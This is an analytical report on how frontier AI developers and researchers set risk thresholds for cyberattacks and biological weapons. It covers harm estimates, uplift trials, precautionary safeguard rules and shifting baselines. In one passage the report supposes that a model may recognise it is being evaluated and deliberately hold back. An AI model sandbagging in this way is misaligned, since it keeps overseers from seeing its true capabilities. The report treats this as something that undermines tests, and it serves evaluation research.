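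The tolerated harm and the test result determine how much protection the safeguards must provide. In the invented example, a model that solves the fourth task would add $1.4 billion of damage, so its safeguards must prevent at least 29% of it. A model that solves the fifth would add $10 billion, so its safeguards must prevent 90%. If the legislature raised the limit to $2 billion, the first model would need nothing extra and the second would need 80%. Campos and colleagues describe a three-way relationship in which any two of these quantities determine the third. They point out that developers currently have few safeguards against the worst dangers. In practice, the level of protection is often fixed, so the developer can stay within the limit only by holding back the capability.

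*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives another fictional example of such a pair, in which a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench must reach a set level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Leading models have since scored far above 60%. The example also leaves open how to stop a paying customer from using the model to attack someone, because this kind of security only protects the model's files from theft. A developer would need a separate control indicator for such misuse, so the framework distinguishes containment measures from measures against misuse after release.

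Stelling and colleagues, who used these pairs to grade developers' safety frameworks, also ask for a risk model that explains why meeting the control threshold keeps the harm within the limit. Without one, a company could pair any two numbers that suited it.

### The added harm from one model

Anterola and colleagues apply the following formula to ten kinds of cyberattack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

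The harm that AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. For ransomware against large companies, the estimate assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it, would bring 5,000 more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The table combines the four most advanced kinds of attack, such as those on software suppliers and power grids, into one row.

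| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | $80bn | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2bn |
| Common malware | $40bn | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | $85bn | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | $55bn | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.3bn |
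| Ransomware, large firms | $100bn | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0bn |
| Data theft, large firms | $50bn | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0bn |
| Advanced attacks | $90bn | about 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10bn | $0.2bn |
| **Total** | **$500bn** | | | | **$67.9bn** |

The total applies to a model that anyone can use over the internet. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a number representing how much danger the model poses compared with that case. The multiplier is 2 for downloadable weights, which raises the added harm to about $136 billion. For public access with safety filters, it is roughly 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers the added harm to $39 billion. For access limited to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for government hackers, who can pose as a legitimate business. The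 added harm is then $0.32 billion.

To stay within the $1 billion limit, the developer must reduce effective access to about 1.5% ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion) of what it would be with unrestricted public use. Several partial safeguards could achieve this together. If one would-be attacker in ten got access, the model's protections halved what that person could do with it, usage limits halved it again, and monitoring missed half of the remaining abuse, then 1.25% would be left. But this figure excludes leaks. If stolen files and dishonest employees alone accounted for 2%, no amount of customer vetting would be enough. The 1.25% figure is also optimistic, because a criminal who can fool an identity check is probably better than most at avoiding the monitors.

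So 1.5% is a target for auditors to check. They would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often users get past the protections, and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Much of this information isn't public, and some of it may not exist. Anthropic's result for its new Fable 5 classifier covers only one technique, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.5%.

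### How far the answer moves

The $500 billion baseline has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and everything else scales with it.

| Yearly harm without AI | Added harm with public access | Access allowed under a $1bn limit |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $13.6bn | 7.4% |
| $500bn | $67.9bn | 1.5% |
| $1,000bn | $135.8bn | 0.7% |

The baseline comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who looked at 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for worldwide security spending. It includes spending on defence as well as losses to attacks. The table puts phishing at $80 billion a year, but reported losses are far smaller. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from all internet crime in 2024, of which Jackson and colleagues cite only about $70 million for phishing. The FBI relies on complaints, mostly from Americans,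 and a stolen password may lead to a larger loss that officials record as another type of crime. These limitations explain some of the thousandfold gap, but it is hard to know how much.

The other inputs have even weaker support. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and costs themselves, and adjusted the ten kinds of attack until they added up to $500 billion. They give no source for the release multipliers. The 60% success rate against large firms comes from Mythos Preview completing The Last Ones, a test whose conditions favour the attacker, in 6 of 10 attempts. When they instead multiplied estimates for each stage of a real attack, they got 8.4%, and they leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

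Correcting some of the errors would raise the total. The table counts only extra attempts, so it leaves out the added harm from existing criminals who succeed more often with AI. If everyone making the first six kinds of attack reached the AI-assisted success rate, the same inputs would give about $164 billion of added harm.

Anterola and colleagues limit their firm conclusion to public access, where the total stays above $1 billion across the whole range of baselines. That range accounts fairly for uncertainty in the baseline, but the conclusion also depends on their guesses about how many attacks AI adds. With the central baseline, those guesses would have to be about 68 times too high to bring the total down to $1 billion. For phishing, this would mean that AI increased attempts by 0.3% rather than 20%. An effect that small seems unlikely, but nobody has measured it.

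A more basic problem with using the calculation to set a cut-off is that the test result barely affects it. Results on The Last Ones determine only the two rows for large firms, while about 73% of the added harm comes from the low-skill attacks in the first four rows. The total is $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5's 2 completions out of 10, and still $49.9 billion with none. The access allowed under a $1 billion limit is 1.5% for the strongest of these models and 2% for one that never finishes. A weaker model would presumably help phishers less as well, but the calculation doesn't measure that. Even a score of zero would not make public access acceptable, so the harm estimate can't be used to decide where on the test to draw the line. Anterola and colleagues justify drawing it at the first completion by the jump in test results, and say it would stand even if the harm figures changed.

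The $1 billion limit comes from California law, where it refers to damage from a single incident, while $67.9 billion is a total for a year, most of it from attacks that cost their victims between $10,000 and $550,000 each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough guide. Their inputs also allow a closer comparison, by single incident. Two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion on average, and AI would add roughly one successful attack of these kinds every 380 years. Attacks on software suppliers cost $500 million on average, and AI would add about one successful attack every three years. Some of those would cost more than $1 billion, but there is no estimate of how widely losses vary around the average, so the number is unknown. A model could fail a limit on total yearly damage and still pass a limit on the chance of a catastrophe,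 or the reverse.

### A network of probabilities for phishing

All these results are single figures because Anterola and colleagues put off carrying the ranges through the calculation. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed building the uncertainty in from the start with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Each point, or node, represents something uncertain, such as how convincing an AI-written email is. An arrow between two nodes means that the first affects the chances of the second. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the rest.

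They object that a fixed capability threshold is hard to update when new evidence arrives. In their design, the last node in the network would give the probability of each risk level (low, medium, high or intolerable).

Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, where researchers have studied both attack and defence. In one experiment they cite, an automated system researched its targets and emailed them, and 54% clicked on the link. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. In the same study, an Anthropic model from 2024 recognised 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Jackson and colleagues also report that the number of observed phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. This is weaker evidence about AI, since ChatGPT appeared only about halfway through that period.

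They draw a network that leads from the AI's command of language and the strength of the email filter to whether an employee opens a malicious email, but they present it only as an illustration. A smaller version with partly invented numbers shows how one would work. Suppose criminals' AI tools are equally likely to write ordinary or expert-level emails. Filters stop 90% of the ordinary ones and 70% of the expert-level ones, and the people who receive the rest click at the rates from the experiment, 12% and 54%. The chance that an email leads to a click is:

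(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.12) + (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.54) = 8.7%

If a new test shows that the tools write expert-level emails every time, the chance rises to 16.2%. If filters then improve and stop 97% of such emails, it falls to 1.6%. Analysts can also run the network backward. In the first version, if an employee has clicked, there is a 93% chance that the email was expert-level. A full network would give the filter rates as ranges. People who disagreed about the danger could use it to find the node where their disagreement starts.

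The method has limits, most of which its supporters acknowledge. The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes, so it can't directly represent criminals changing their emails after the filters improve, which is the behaviour that makes misuse hard to model. The number of probabilities required also grows quickly. A node that depends on five others, each with three possible states, needs probabilities for 243 combinations. Experts would have to supply many of these, and they often disagree. Industry reports could fill some gaps, but companies that sell protection against phishing have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

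A developer who uses a network still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model. If the network estimates a 15% chance of intolerable risk, someone must already have decided whether 15% is too high, and that decision also sets a threshold. Jackson and colleagues accept that statistics can't determine what is intolerable, and leave that to society.

### Three choices about values

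Koessler and colleagues identify three choices that someone would have to make even with perfect data: how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain.

The $67.9 billion figure excludes AI's benefits to defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, and to about $18 billion if it cancelled all of it. How much harm defenders can prevent is a factual question. But if large banks got most of the protection while small hospitals suffered most of the attacks, no calculation could show that the banks' gain made up for the hospitals' loss. Maritime regulators faced a version of this problem. They calculated the economic benefit of aviation for each death it causes and applied the same ratio to ships.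 However, they measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as scientific discoveries.

On the figures above, moving from filtered public access to vetted customers cuts the added harm from $39 billion to $0.32 billion, but it also shuts out students, small firms and the volunteers who maintain free software, many of whom would use the model to fix flaws. A regulator could set a looser limit on harm where safeguards are more burdensome. Or, like British nuclear regulators, it could weigh that burden only when the harm is below a fixed upper limit. The looser limit might well appeal more to a volunteer who can't get access than to a patient in a hospital that criminals have attacked.

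The baseline is also uncertain by a factor of ten. A regulator who plans for $100 billion would allow 7.4% of public access, and if the true figure is $1 trillion, the added harm will be about ten times the limit. A regulator who plans for $1 trillion would allow 0.7%, and may turn away many legitimate users unnecessarily. More research could narrow the range, but until then the regulator has to decide which mistake would be worse. Regulators with far better data have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable chance ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion.

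## Biological weapons: acting when tests cannot show whether the line is crossed

There is almost no record of real biological attacks against which to check estimates of the harm from AI-assisted ones, whereas the record for cyberattacks is long. Anterola and colleagues put the modern rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero. Experts must therefore estimate all three parts of the expected-harm formula (attempts, chance of success and harm per success) by judging events that have never happened, and they may never find out if they are wrong by a factor of a hundred.

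Developers still worry about biology more consistently than about any other kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that every leading developer's safety framework mentions it. One reason is that a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to harm. Another is that laboratory equipment and materials have become cheaper and easier to get, which removes obstacles that used to protect people without any deliberate safeguards.

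### Knowledge and practical skill

An attacker has to make a plan, get materials, do the laboratory work and deliver the weapon. A chatbot can help most with the plan, which is largely information. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 40% chance of getting the plan right, and then chances of 10%, 2% and 5% at the three later stages. The chance of getting through all four is 1 in 25,000. An AI model that made the plan perfect would raise this overall chance to 1 in 10,000. A model that instead raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 2% to 50% would raise the overall chance to 1 in 1,000.

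So a test of planning can miss most of the danger, or find a large effect where the remaining obstacles still stop nearly everyone. Even a small increase in the chance of success matters when the harm is extreme. The better plan raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by only 6 in 100,000, but if the weapon would kill a million people, that is 60 more expected deaths per attempt.

The practical obstacles may also be weaker than they look. Anterola and colleagues note that an attacker can get past some stages by more than one route, so a single low probability for such a stage understates the danger. They also note that automated laboratories could let an attacker rely on information instead of practical skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio,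 which builds many of the biological tests developers use.

### Whose uplift counts

OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers novices who want to create known biological threats. Anthropic's lower threshold covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and Google DeepMind's covers "low to medium resourced actors". Anterola and colleagues think these are close enough to make a common threshold plausible, but only the wording agrees. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold. Its upper threshold covers expert-backed teams working on something far worse than past catastrophes. The company conceded that, read literally, "many models already" give such teams significant help, but said this reading misses the risks it has in mind and it would probably change the wording.

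How much a model helps may depend on the user's training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that seven specialists tried out the product, which can browse the web and use software for its user. They expected graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields to gain the most. Such people already have laboratory experience and can tell when the model is wrong. The specialists thought the model's mistakes could still set a semi-experienced person back by months. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, likewise suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions.

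A trial with complete beginners could find no benefit from a model that gives real help to someone with two years of laboratory work. Beginners are still worth testing because there are so many more of them. But if a threshold mentions only "novices", whoever recruits the participants has a good deal of control over the result.

### What the trials found

A controlled uplift trial gives one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compares their results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were with the models available in summer 2023.

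Later trials have found effects ranging from none to large, depending on the task. Anthropic reported a planning trial in May 2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes novices solving biology problems on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, run at the research organisation Active Site.

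| Trial | Task | Measure | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Plan how to acquire a weapon, in up to two days | Average score of the plans | 25% | 63% |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Biology problems on a computer | Accuracy | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Completed the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
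| | | Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Anthropic's trial had 8 to 10 people in each group, and specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The company had decided that a score up to 2.8 times the control group's would keep risk acceptable, and that five times or more would mean significant additional risk. People using Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 2.53 times as high. That is inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it too close to the limit to rule the danger out. This was reasonable, because with groups so small the true figure could easily be above 2.8. The upper cut-off was of little use, since the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. (Anthropic had an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which a group could reach only if it refers to the score itself and not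 to the gain.)

Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model improved people's plans, but weak evidence that any participant could have carried one out. The trial was also unusual. Of the seven developers compared in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants.

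The 4.16-fold effect reported in the computer-based study is a ratio of odds; accuracy rose a little more than threefold. Novices with AI often came close to or beat the experts' scores, although AI made no real difference on one set of virology questions with long answers. These tasks are closer to biology than writing a plan is, but they involved no hands-on laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They had free use of an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, but no teaching beyond safety and a short course on using AI. Together, their tasks modelled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless one. About half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without.

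Nine successes are too few to show much about whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. When they planned the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a threshold were set at a doubling, the trial could not show whether these models had crossed it. Completion rates were also higher with AI at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

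The novices may have failed because of bad advice as well as lack of skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often been wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial may have measured a weakness that is smaller in newer models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

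### Trials on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with the leading models of late 2026. Such trials can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with staff of the Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running.

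The newer published trials are about planning. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, fixed their criteria before they started. For the biological plans, participants had to have passed at least one college course in the life sciences but not completed a degree in them. Some participants planned an attack with the model, some without it, and some without it before using it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some plans made with AI contained instructions as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. The same model could therefore cross a threshold worded as "expert-level instruction" but not one worded as "material uplift".

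Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial the company ran when it was about to release its new model, Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan with either Beam or Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion has to rest on how poor the plans were, because both models might help a great deal compared with the internet, and comparing them with each other wouldn't show it. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

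OpenAI has added tests of what a model can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights three: predicting the results of unpublished experiments, inventing new methods in computational biology, and carrying out simulated laboratory work. These tests avoid the cost of recruiting participants and may be more informative about help for experts than about help for novices, but they don't show how much a person would gain from using the model.

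### Why there is no numerical floor

Anterola and colleagues tried to set a minimum threshold for biology as they had for cyberattacks, but concluded that there was too little public evidence. Their cyber proposal uses a single test that covers a whole attack, has outside acceptance, and was hard enough to distinguish between models. They found no biological test with all three properties. A widely used set of virology questions has outside acceptance, and models can still score higher on it, but it covers only one stage of the path to a weapon. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering the whole path, but nobody else can repeat them. In one series, the measured uplift rose from 1.82 to 1.97 between two Claude models, against a threshold of 2, and then the next model seemed slightly less helpful. The groups were small and no margins of error were published, so these changes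 may all be due to chance.

They say the field lacks a set of expert estimates of how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage. The estimates would have to cover the full path, start from an explicit baseline without AI, and use a method that several companies accept. Each existing exercise has some of these features but not all. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the European Union's AI Act.

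Anterola and colleagues describe how the threshold would work once the estimates exist. Analysts would run many simulations based on the experts' ranges, and the threshold would be crossed if the uplift at the 90th percentile exceeded a figure fixed in advance, such as a doubling. The increase would have to come mainly from the practical stages, since models are already near the ceiling on planning. On the natural reading of this rule, safeguards would become compulsory before there was proof, once there was a one-in-ten chance that AI had doubled an attacker's odds.

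### Two companies act without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to get its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model required them, but could no longer rule this out. That was enough under Anthropic's policy, which applies the stronger safeguards to a model that reaches a threshold and also to one that the company has not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it.

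The test results were mixed. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the 27 that Anthropic had set as the level of concern. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled the danger out and a score above 80% would have confirmed it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 55% and about 64%, both in the inconclusive range. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with ordinary safeguards because the rest of the evidence looked less worrying. "Cannot be ruled out" was a judgement about all the results together, and another company might have drawn the line differently, perhaps putting both models on the same side.

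Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, while stating that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It used almost the same words about GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's models before ChatGPT Agent had already been close to that threshold, and the company reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model over it. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as saying that releasing ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, presented the decision as a good example for other developers.

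### The two decision rules

Both companies followed the same rule: apply safeguards unless the developer can rule out that the model has crossed the line. The alternative is to apply them only once the model is shown to have crossed it. The two rules give the same answer when the evidence is clear. When it is unclear, a developer following the first rule may put safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, while one following the second may leave them off a model that does.

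If a developer following the precautionary rule makes a mistake, it is likely to be guarding a harmless model. The developer then pays for extra computing and security, and its filters sometimes block legitimate scientists. Anthropic admitted that its classifiers would produce some false alarms of this kind, and it set up exemptions for vetted organisations. The consequences are more serious for a model with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. If the developer cannot rule out a danger, it may be unable to release the model at all.

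Waiting for proof avoids those drawbacks but leaves a dangerous model without safeguards until the proof arrives. For biology, the proof would be either an attack or a convincing laboratory trial, which may not finish before the model is outdated. Adding an unnecessary filter is the easier mistake to correct, since the developer can remove it later, while an epidemic can't be undone.

A rough calculation shows when safeguards are worth their cost. Suppose they cost $100 million and work perfectly, and an unguarded model past the line would add one chance in 1,000 of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected damage from a model past the line is then $1 billion, so the safeguards are worth buying if there is more than a 10% chance that the model is past it. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 1%. These figures are invented, but they would have to be quite different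 to justify waiting until the model is more likely than not to be past the line. Waiting is much easier to defend for a harm such as petty fraud, where the damage might be little more than the cost of the safeguards.

If no available test can rule out the danger, the precautionary rule puts every capable model above the threshold, which then no longer separates one model from another. The rule's supporters tend not to mention this weakness, but something like it may be happening. Anthropic called its decision on Opus 4 provisional and said it might remove the safeguards after further study. Nearly a year later, it was still treating its new models as past the same threshold, and OpenAI was still treating its own as High. The safeguards may well have been right for all of these models. But a developer that wants to show its model is safe needs to know what evidence would count, and so far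 neither company has a biology test that a strong model could fail clearly enough to show that it falls below the threshold.

### When a reassuring result misleads

A poor score is evidence of safety only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or added software might improve them. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the product apparently changed and began to answer after about 15 seconds instead of searching and reasoning at length. On some questions it then scored below an older model. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. A determined attacker with more practice might get more help, although participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

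Tests can also mislead when models already score near or above experts on them. Such a test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, so a developer may instead ask whether the new model does better than the last one. A series of small changes can then hide the crossing of a threshold. Anthropic used a set of "creative biology" questions this way when it tested Claude Opus 4 for more advanced biological threats. It counted a score level with Claude Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that the new model was safe, although Sonnet 3.7 had scored 41% and SecureBio expected human experts to score only about 10%. Opus 4 scored 45%. Anthropic recognized the problem, which it compared to boiling a frog, and therefore gave the test little weight.

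A model may also recognise that it is being evaluated and hold back. Anterola and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for why a newer model seemed less helpful than the one before in Anthropic's series of trials, but they can't tell whether the cause was this, a real decline or chance. This possibility undermines a test more than the others do, because better prompts and harder questions don't necessarily remove it.

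Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. A model that can browse the web may find the answers to a test online and score well without having the skill. Under the precautionary rule, this error leads to unnecessary safeguards, which cost money and cause inconvenience. Underestimating a model is worse, because safeguards that are needed would be switched off.

### Secrecy about the criteria

Someone checking Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 could look up the 2.8 and the 2.53, but not what the participants had to plan or how Deloitte scored their plans. Anthropic withholds some of its biological thresholds and results. It gives no details of the attacks it worries about most, in case the details encourage someone to attempt one. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic shares its list of specific capabilities of concern only with selected organisations, such as government institutes,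 and that Meta does not describe how its threat scenarios would unfold.

A precise biological threshold would have to name the steps that stop most attackers. A public test of those steps would be partly a guide to them, and it would let developers train their models on the answers. A realistic biological test contains the dangerous knowledge itself, whereas a cyber test can use an invented network that can be described openly.

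Outsiders must therefore take the most important judgements on trust. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that its public version leaves out information that could help attackers, but also proprietary information and unfinished analyses, so readers can't tell why a particular detail is missing. Danger doesn't explain every omission, either. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no developer's report met a shared standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

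xAI's biological threshold is the easiest to check in public. It requires the company's model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. But this measures how often the model refuses, and a model could meet the threshold while containing all the information an attacker needs.

Developers could publish much about their tests without publishing a recipe. Gupta and colleagues published their rules for recruiting participants, the minimum scale of attack, the comparison group and the scoring scales, but left out the plans themselves. Anthropic's cut-offs of 2.8 and 5 helped no attacker. The tasks and answers would remain secret, and somebody with clearance would have to inspect them. Secrecy can also keep information from the developer. The US nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks but, to protect its own secrets, gives the company only high-level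 results. A developer in that position can follow the rule it has been given but can't explain to a competitor why the threshold is set where it is.

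## How agreed lines move: baselines, competitors and revisions

A developer can keep to its threshold for years while the danger it accepts keeps rising. This happens if it compares each new model with a baseline that has itself moved, if it is allowed to relax its safeguards because a competitor is careless, or if it rewrites the threshold. Any of these can be reasonable, but the people who agreed on the threshold need some way to tell whether a change is a reasonable adjustment or a weakening of the original commitment.

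### Marginal risk and its baselines

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or rival models. Absolute risk is the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. For example, a company may be able to show that its model helps a terrorist no more than a search engine does, even if it doesn't know how likely the terrorist is to succeed.

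The result depends on the baseline, and developers use different ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's previous model and competitors' models. Some frameworks also use internet search as a baseline.

| Baseline | Example | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks | Very little |
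| Search engines and other public tools | Amazon's thresholds | New public tools, possibly including AI models |
| The developer's previous model | The AI Security Institute's 2024 test of an upgraded Claude model | Each release by that developer |
| Rival models | Microsoft's comparison with models that have downloadable weights | Each release by anybody |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about stating which they meant.

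The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A model might triple a novice's chance of success compared with using the internet, yet barely improve on last year's models. Reflection used a post-AI baseline when it compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, and so did Anthropic when it compared Fable 5 with older models.

### Ten small increases

Suppose a developer allows no release to raise the risk of misuse by more than 10% over the previous model. The risk starts at 100 units of expected harm a year, and each of the next ten releases raises it by 5%.

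| Release | Risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 162.9 | 5% | 63% |

Each release stays well inside the limit, but together the ten releases raise the risk by 63%. The increases also grow, from 5 units for the first release to nearly 8 for the tenth. If the developer had measured from the original 100 units, the second release would have broken the rule. A developer that used its full 10% every time would end up at 259 units.

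Researchers call this the "boiling frog" effect, and it can happen without anyone cheating. It can speed up when several companies each compare their models with the best one on the market, because ten releases may then take months instead of years.

Stating the limit as a percentage makes the problem worse. Koessler and colleagues want developers to express increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means thousands more deaths, while a 5% rise in shark attack deaths means less than one. But a limit of 5 extra units per release would still allow ten releases to add 50. Preventing this buildup requires a fixed starting point or a cap on the total.

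A fixed baseline can also overstate the risk a new model adds. In 2030, a developer still measuring from 2023 would count a lot of help that anyone could get elsewhere against its new model, so even a weak model might cross the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum presents static historical standards and marginal risk as two approaches that developers have to weigh. A developer could report results from both, which would at least show how far the baseline had moved.

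### When the capability is already available

There is a good argument for using what already exists as the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Withholding such a model would inconvenience students and small companies, but criminals would download a different one.

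Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold before an unguarded model makes safeguards on an equally capable one useless. Attackers must know about the unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Suppose 100 fraudsters want an AI model's help, and an unguarded model with downloadable weights is as good as the best-known commercial product. If all 100 know this and can run the unguarded model, safeguards on the commercial product stop nobody, but if 30 of them have never heard of it or lack the hardware, the safeguards stop those 30. The third condition can fail when the models have different strengths, because a criminal might plan with one and write code with the other.

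So the argument is sound where the conditions hold, but someone has to check that they do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines. It also warns that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm will follow, because others can train an open model further and weaken its protections.

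Including open models in the baseline causes a further problem. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the baseline can only rise, whereas it can fall when a company withdraws a model it runs on its own computers. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman and colleagues warn that comparing each new release with existing models could let risk grow exponentially. They call the practice "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" when developers apply it to successive open-weight releases.

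*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, rejects the idea of marginal risk. Its example is a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second laboratory like that would nearly double the risk, and the first one's existence would not excuse it. The comparison suits accidents better than misuse, because an attacker who already has one adequate model may gain little from another.

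In an example from Williams and colleagues that is closer to misuse, a man works at five asbestos mines during his career, and exposure at any two would be enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that its dust made no difference, because the other four mines would have made him ill anyway. Five developers with equally dangerous models could all make the same argument.

### Clauses about competitors

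Several companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, has the most conditions. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

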